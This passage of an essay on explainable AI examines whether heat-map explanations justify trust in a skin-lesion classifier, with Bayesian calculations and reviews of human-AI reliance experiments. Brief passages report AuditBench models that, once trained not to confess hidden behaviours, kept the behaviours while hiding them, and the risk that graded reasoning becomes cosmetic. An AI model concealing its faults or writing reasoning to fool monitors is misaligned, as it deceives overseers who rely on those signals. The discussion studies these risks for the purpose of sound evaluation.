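The error rates can also change because of what the company does with the method. Suppose it retrains the classifier with a penalty whenever the method flags the ruler. Some of the resulting classifiers will stop using the ruler, but others may go on using it in a way the method doesn't detect. If the share of ruler-reliant classifiers that escape the flag rises from 20 to 70 per cent, then

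P(lesion | no flag) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.53,

instead of 0.8. The heat map is just as clean as before, but it is now almost worthless as evidence.

This calculation assumes that half the classifiers still use the lesion. If the penalty raised that share to 80 per cent, the probability after a clean heat map would be 0.82. Nearly all of that would come from the success of the repair, which the company would need other evidence to confirm.

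Cropping the rulers out of the training photographs doesn't create this problem, because the training then doesn't reward the classifier for a clean heat map. Discarding flagged classifiers can also be harmless. If each new version is equally likely to use the lesion or the ruler, whatever the earlier ones did, the first version without a flag still uses the lesion with probability 0.8. But if the archive is equally likely to make every version use the lesion or every version use the ruler, repeated attempts weaken the test. When all the versions use the ruler and flags are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five goes unflagged. If the company then reports only that it obtained a version without a flag, the probability that this version uses the lesion falls to about 0.60.

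AuditBench shows that training can reduce a sign of a fault without removing the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess to their hidden behaviours. The models then confessed far less often but still showed those behaviours. An auditor who relied on confessions would have thought the models had improved.

Developers of language models face this problem when they read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that it hides this reasoning from automated graders. If graders had access to the reasoning and their scores were used in training, a model could earn better scores by writing reasoning that looked good, even if its behaviour did not improve. Hiding the reasoning is meant to keep it independent of the training it is used to check. The protection is incomplete because the same network produces both the reasoning and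 the answers, so training on the answers alone can still change the reasoning.

The company could use one explanation method for the repair and save another for the final examination, just as it saves photographs for the final test. The second method would have to make different mistakes from the first. If both compute their heat maps from the same internal signals, training a classifier against one may stop both from detecting the fault. The company could check this by planting the ruler fault in several new classifiers, training them against the first method, and counting how many the second still flags.

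## Explanations in the hands of the user after deployment

A doctor who looks at heat maps while using the classifier may notice some of its mistakes, and then fewer of them will reach her patients, even though the classifier itself keeps making them. Patients usually rely on an AI together with the person who uses it, a pair that Ferrario and Loi call an AI-user dyad. The dyad's reliability is how often its joint decisions are correct, and Ferrario and Loi think explainability can give the public a reason to trust the dyad.

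### Trusting a user who doubts the AI

Ferrario and Loi describe an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a lesion is cancerous. He is tempted to follow his own judgement, but the AI is on average more accurate than doctors with his experience. He calls up a heat map and sees that the pixels contributing most to the output are far from the lesion. He can't see how they could be related to the disease, so he ignores the AI. If he is right, the explanation has made the doctor and the AI together more reliable without changing the AI.

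Whether the dermatologist should ignore the AI depends on how often its heat maps look like this when it is right. Suppose that out of 1,000 lesions the AI classifies 900 correctly and he classifies 800 correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 260 lesions, and the AI will be right on about 180 of those, so if he knows only that they disagree, he should follow the AI.

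Suppose the heat map is bright away from the lesion for 60 per cent of the AI's mistakes and 10 per cent of its correct outputs, and the dermatologist overrides the AI only when he sees this. He will correct 48 mistakes and introduce 18, so the pair will classify 930 lesions correctly, more than either would alone. But if the map is bright away from the lesion for 30 per cent of both mistakes and correct outputs, he will correct 24 mistakes and introduce 54. The pair will classify only 870 correctly, fewer than the AI would alone, even though the dermatologist's reasoning was just as sensible.

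Ferrario and Loi accept a condition of this kind. They mention the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who doubts that physicians can detect an AI's errors, and say they care about explainability only insofar as it helps physicians do so.

Their view implies that the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust AI fully. This seems paradoxical but is consistent, because the patient trusts the doctor and the AI together, while the doctor only partly trusts the AI. Similarly, airline passengers can trust a crew partly because the co-pilot checks what the captain does.

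It is less clear that Ferrario and Loi can treat the pair so differently from the AI alone. A hospital could give its dermatologists 200 lesions with known diagnoses, let them use the AI, and count the correct decisions. A good result would justify trust in the pair whether or not the dermatologists had seen heat maps, so explainability would be as inessential here as Ferrario and Loi say it is for the AI alone. They treat the pair differently because patients are unlikely to see such data and so need a proxy for reliability. But explainability is a good proxy only if pairs with explanations tend to be more reliable than pairs without them. Ferrario and Loi call for experiments to test this.

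### Whether users keep questioning

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) describes a conflict between trusting a system and benefiting from its explanations. A doctor has to think critically about an explanation to benefit from it. But on the philosopher Nguyen's account of trust, which the paper uses, trusting something means putting questions about its reliability out of one's mind, so she can't do both at once. Helping to develop the system may make this worse. In the paper's hypothetical example, a clinician named Zoe who has helped develop a system is more likely to leave it unquestioned because she believes it suits her needs.

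The paper suggests that one solution may be to have different people do the trusting and the questioning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who questions an AI. But this works only as long as the doctor keeps questioning. If the heat maps look sensible for six months, she will be inclined to look at them less, and she may miss an error in the seventh. Visser and colleagues discuss research that treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that someone can have plenty of both and pursue opportunities while watching for risks. That may be a good attitude for a doctor, but watching for risks takes time, and a major reason to trust a system is to save time.

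A field experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, suggests that the worry is realistic. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each with help from an AI. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills, according to an account by Ethan Mollick quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people have less incentive to make an effort as the AI improves.

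Experienced recruiters tended to think more independently. Experience improved results with the AI that was 75 per cent accurate, but worsened them with the one that was 85 per cent accurate, and especially with one that was always right. This is a problem for the idea that patients should want a doctor who doubts the AI. Her doubts help patients only if the AI makes errors and she can tell roughly when, since any departure from the advice of an AI that never errs is a mistake.

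### What explanations do to joint accuracy

Even without explanations, an AI's accuracy can be a poor guide to how accurate people are when they use it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of explanations on 200 participants. According to Buijsman, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the output of an AI that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change their answers. The control group, which saw no explanations, was 55.5 per cent accurate without the AI and 53.9 per cent accurate with it.

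Buijsman's explanation is that participants kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements with the AI. That would explain why the AI helped so little, but not why accuracy fell. There were only two possible answers, so if participants had switched in 28 per cent of disagreements regardless of who was right, their accuracy would have risen 28 per cent of the way from their unaided 55.5 per cent to the AI's 86 per cent, reaching about 64 per cent. Either they switched mainly when the AI was wrong, or the AI was less accurate on the reviews they saw.

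Explanations can make people who use an AI more accurate without helping them catch its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations increased appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. It rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its advice into one recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split the advice up. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. People may simply have followed the AI slightly more often, which would raise accuracy if the AI is usually right. If so, a hospital could try to get the same benefit without explanations by asking its doctors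 to defer to the AI more.

Research on language models has found a similar pattern. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or the explanation contained inconsistencies. The inconsistencies are closest to what Ferrario and Loi have in mind, since a visible flaw in the explanation gave people a reason to doubt the answer. People would not have that reason if a wrong answer came with a fluent, consistent explanation.

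*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two reasons a person and an AI may perform worse together than they could. The person may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or may follow it about the right amount but on the wrong cases. The paper calls the resulting losses in performance reliance loss and discrimination loss. It measures both in an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which some participants saw heat maps and others were instead told how accurate the AI was. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller among people who were told the accuracy.

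A single accuracy figure for all the reviews can help people decide which outputs to follow. Someone who knows that an AI is right nearly nine times in ten can compare this with her own confidence in each case, and follow the AI unless she is almost certain of her own answer. This result is awkward for Ferrario and Loi, who expect explanations to be especially useful for deciding when to doubt an AI, because here a test score did better.

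The best evidence for their view comes from explanations that make an answer easier to check. Buijsman cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) that tailored explanations to the task for this purpose. People relied less on incorrect outputs, and overall performance improved. A maze illustrates why this might work. If an AI says which exit someone can reach, the user can check the answer by following a line that shows the route. The route proves the answer correct even if the AI found the answer another way, so the explanation doesn't have to be faithful.

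A heat map can't prove that a lesion is harmless. The closest an explanation might come to proof is to point to an irregular border, which the dermatologist can then examine and judge for himself. Explanations should therefore help a person working with an AI more when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

Explanations may also help when an AI gets worse. In an experiment by Spatola (2024) that Buijsman describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so just as much after its answers became less accurate.

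### Users who debug the AI

Perhaps doctors would spot errors better if they had practised on some beforehand. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this idea with 234 people, again using fake hotel reviews. Participants judged two sets of ten reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about eight reviews in each set. LIME highlighted the ten words that had contributed most to each output. Between the two sets, three of the four groups did a debugging exercise on eight further reviews, in which they corrected highlights, said whether the AI's advice was right, and received feedback. The exercise was meant to train the users and left the AI unchanged.

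After the exercise, these groups relied on the AI less but were no better at recognising its mistakes. Their accuracy with the AI's help fell from 67 to 63 per cent, although they could have scored 80 per cent by always following it. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched 38 per cent of the time before the exercise and 30 per cent after. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64 per cent of the time before and 61 per cent after.

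This doesn't show that learning about an AI's faults is useless, and He and colleagues don't claim that it does. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so tiredness may explain some of the fall. The exercise was also misleading about how often the AI was wrong, because half of the advice in it was wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task. Participants had to correct the highlights to fit guidelines for spotting fake reviews. If a model uses a poor clue, a highlight that shows this is accurate, and "correcting" it hides a fault that the user needs to know about. A better exercise would show people a representative sample of outputs and teach them which highlights tend to accompany errors.

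### What questionnaires measure

Many studies of explanations and trust don't count correct decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found a weak correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means that one accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. The results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation.

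A questionnaire measures people's stated attitude to a system, not the accuracy of their decisions. If heat maps made doctors equally enthusiastic about good and bad classifiers, reported trust would rise, but patients would not benefit and might be worse off. Reported trust can also fall because an explanation is useful, as with the first heat map of the ruler classifier. Nor does reported trust necessarily match how much people rely on a system. In the debugging experiment, it fell only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, while people became less willing to switch to the AI's answer. Atf and Lewis advise designers to focus on making systems trustworthy instead of trying to change how people feel about them.

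### Buijsman's argument from outcomes

Buijsman replies to defenders of opaque AI, such as London and Krishnan, that even people who care only about outcomes have reason to want explanations.

Buijsman points out that in most high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on how that person uses the AI. Telling them how accurate it is may not be enough. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with an AI 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and still agreed 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people accept correct outputs and notice incorrect ones, because checking the outputs would take less effort.

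His other reason is that explanations help people challenge mistakes after a decision and help developers fix them, which improves outcomes over time. Someone refused a loan may accept every fact the bank used and still object to how its system weighed them, but she can't make that objection without knowing the weights. Developers can also fix an error more precisely if they know what caused it.

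Buijsman concedes that current methods mostly fail to provide the explanations his argument calls for. In the experiments he reviews, feature scores and counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve people's decisions, and they didn't help people predict the systems' outputs. He concludes that the explanations failed to produce understanding, so the experiments provide little evidence about what understanding would do. This is a reasonable defence, although feature attributions did help people predict a model's answers in the controlled experiment with huskies and wolves.

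He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate explainable one. So his argument shows that a high score for the AI alone is not enough to establish that outcomes will be good, but not that good outcomes require explanations.

Buijsman proposes giving opaque systems different roles in important decisions rather than banning them. They should generally not produce an answer that a person then accepts or rejects. One of his examples is a system for sepsis that suggests hypotheses and further tests, leaving doctors to make a diagnosis from test results they understand. In another, an AI replaces one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram, and a woman has further tests if either the AI or the remaining radiologist flags a possible cancer. This made screening more efficient and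 more sensitive. In his third example, an insurer's AI approves straightforward claims, and an employee examines the rest without seeing any advice from it. In each case, somebody can, without explaining the AI, explain the decisions that people are likely to contest.

The mammogram arrangement would be easy to copy at the skin clinic. The repaired classifier finds 84 per cent of melanomas and wrongly flags 25 per cent of harmless lesions. Suppose the doctor, working alone, finds 80 per cent and wrongly flags 15 per cent. If they work separately and make their mistakes independently, at least one of them will flag 97 per cent of melanomas and 36 per cent of harmless lesions. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some melanomas are hard for both. The pair would still miss far fewer cancers than either would alone, without a heat map, though they would raise more false alarms. *Beyond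 AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements in this way improves accuracy. Its data include earlier experiments in which people saw explanations.

Under this proposal, an opaque AI can still lead people to make mistakes. If the sepsis system never suggests the test that would have revealed an infection, the doctors can fully explain their diagnosis from the tests they ran and still be wrong because of the AI. Buijsman's case for this role assumes that doctors remain able to judge for themselves which tests a patient needs. The doctor at the skin clinic might look less carefully because she knows that the classifier will examine the photograph too.

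### Errors found in use

Some faults appear only after people have started using a system. *Attitudinal Tensions* notes that explanations can then help trace what went wrong, even if users stopped studying them long ago. Suppose a biopsy shows that the repaired classifier classified a melanoma as harmless, and the heat map is bright over a dressing at the edge of the photograph. The doctor tells the company, which uses this clue to start debugging again. It pastes dressings into other photographs, finds that they change the output, and retrains the classifier.

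Repairing the classifier produces a new model, so the test of the previous version doesn't apply to it. A repair can also cause new errors. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 melanomas, the new classifier finds 10 that the old one missed because of dressings, but misses 15 that the old one found. The doctor would see that the company had fixed the fault she reported, even though the classifier had become worse at finding melanomas overall.

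Her clinic's error reports can't replace a fresh test. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so if she and the classifier both call a melanoma harmless, nobody may find out for months. If the clinic reports fewer errors after the update, the classifier may have improved, or the doctors may be checking less carefully. The photographs that revealed the fault can't be used for the final test either, because the developers have already used them.

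Even a sound test of the new classifier may not show that the doctor and the classifier do better together. A doctor who has used the old version for a year knows where it tends to fail, and she may keep checking photographs with dressings while the new version makes its mistakes on other photographs. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse with the more accurate AI than with the less accurate one. The testing office should therefore also compare the decisions doctors make with each version.

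All this testing is expensive, so the company may reasonably combine several repairs into one update. In the meantime, it can warn doctors to double-check any photograph that shows a dressing.
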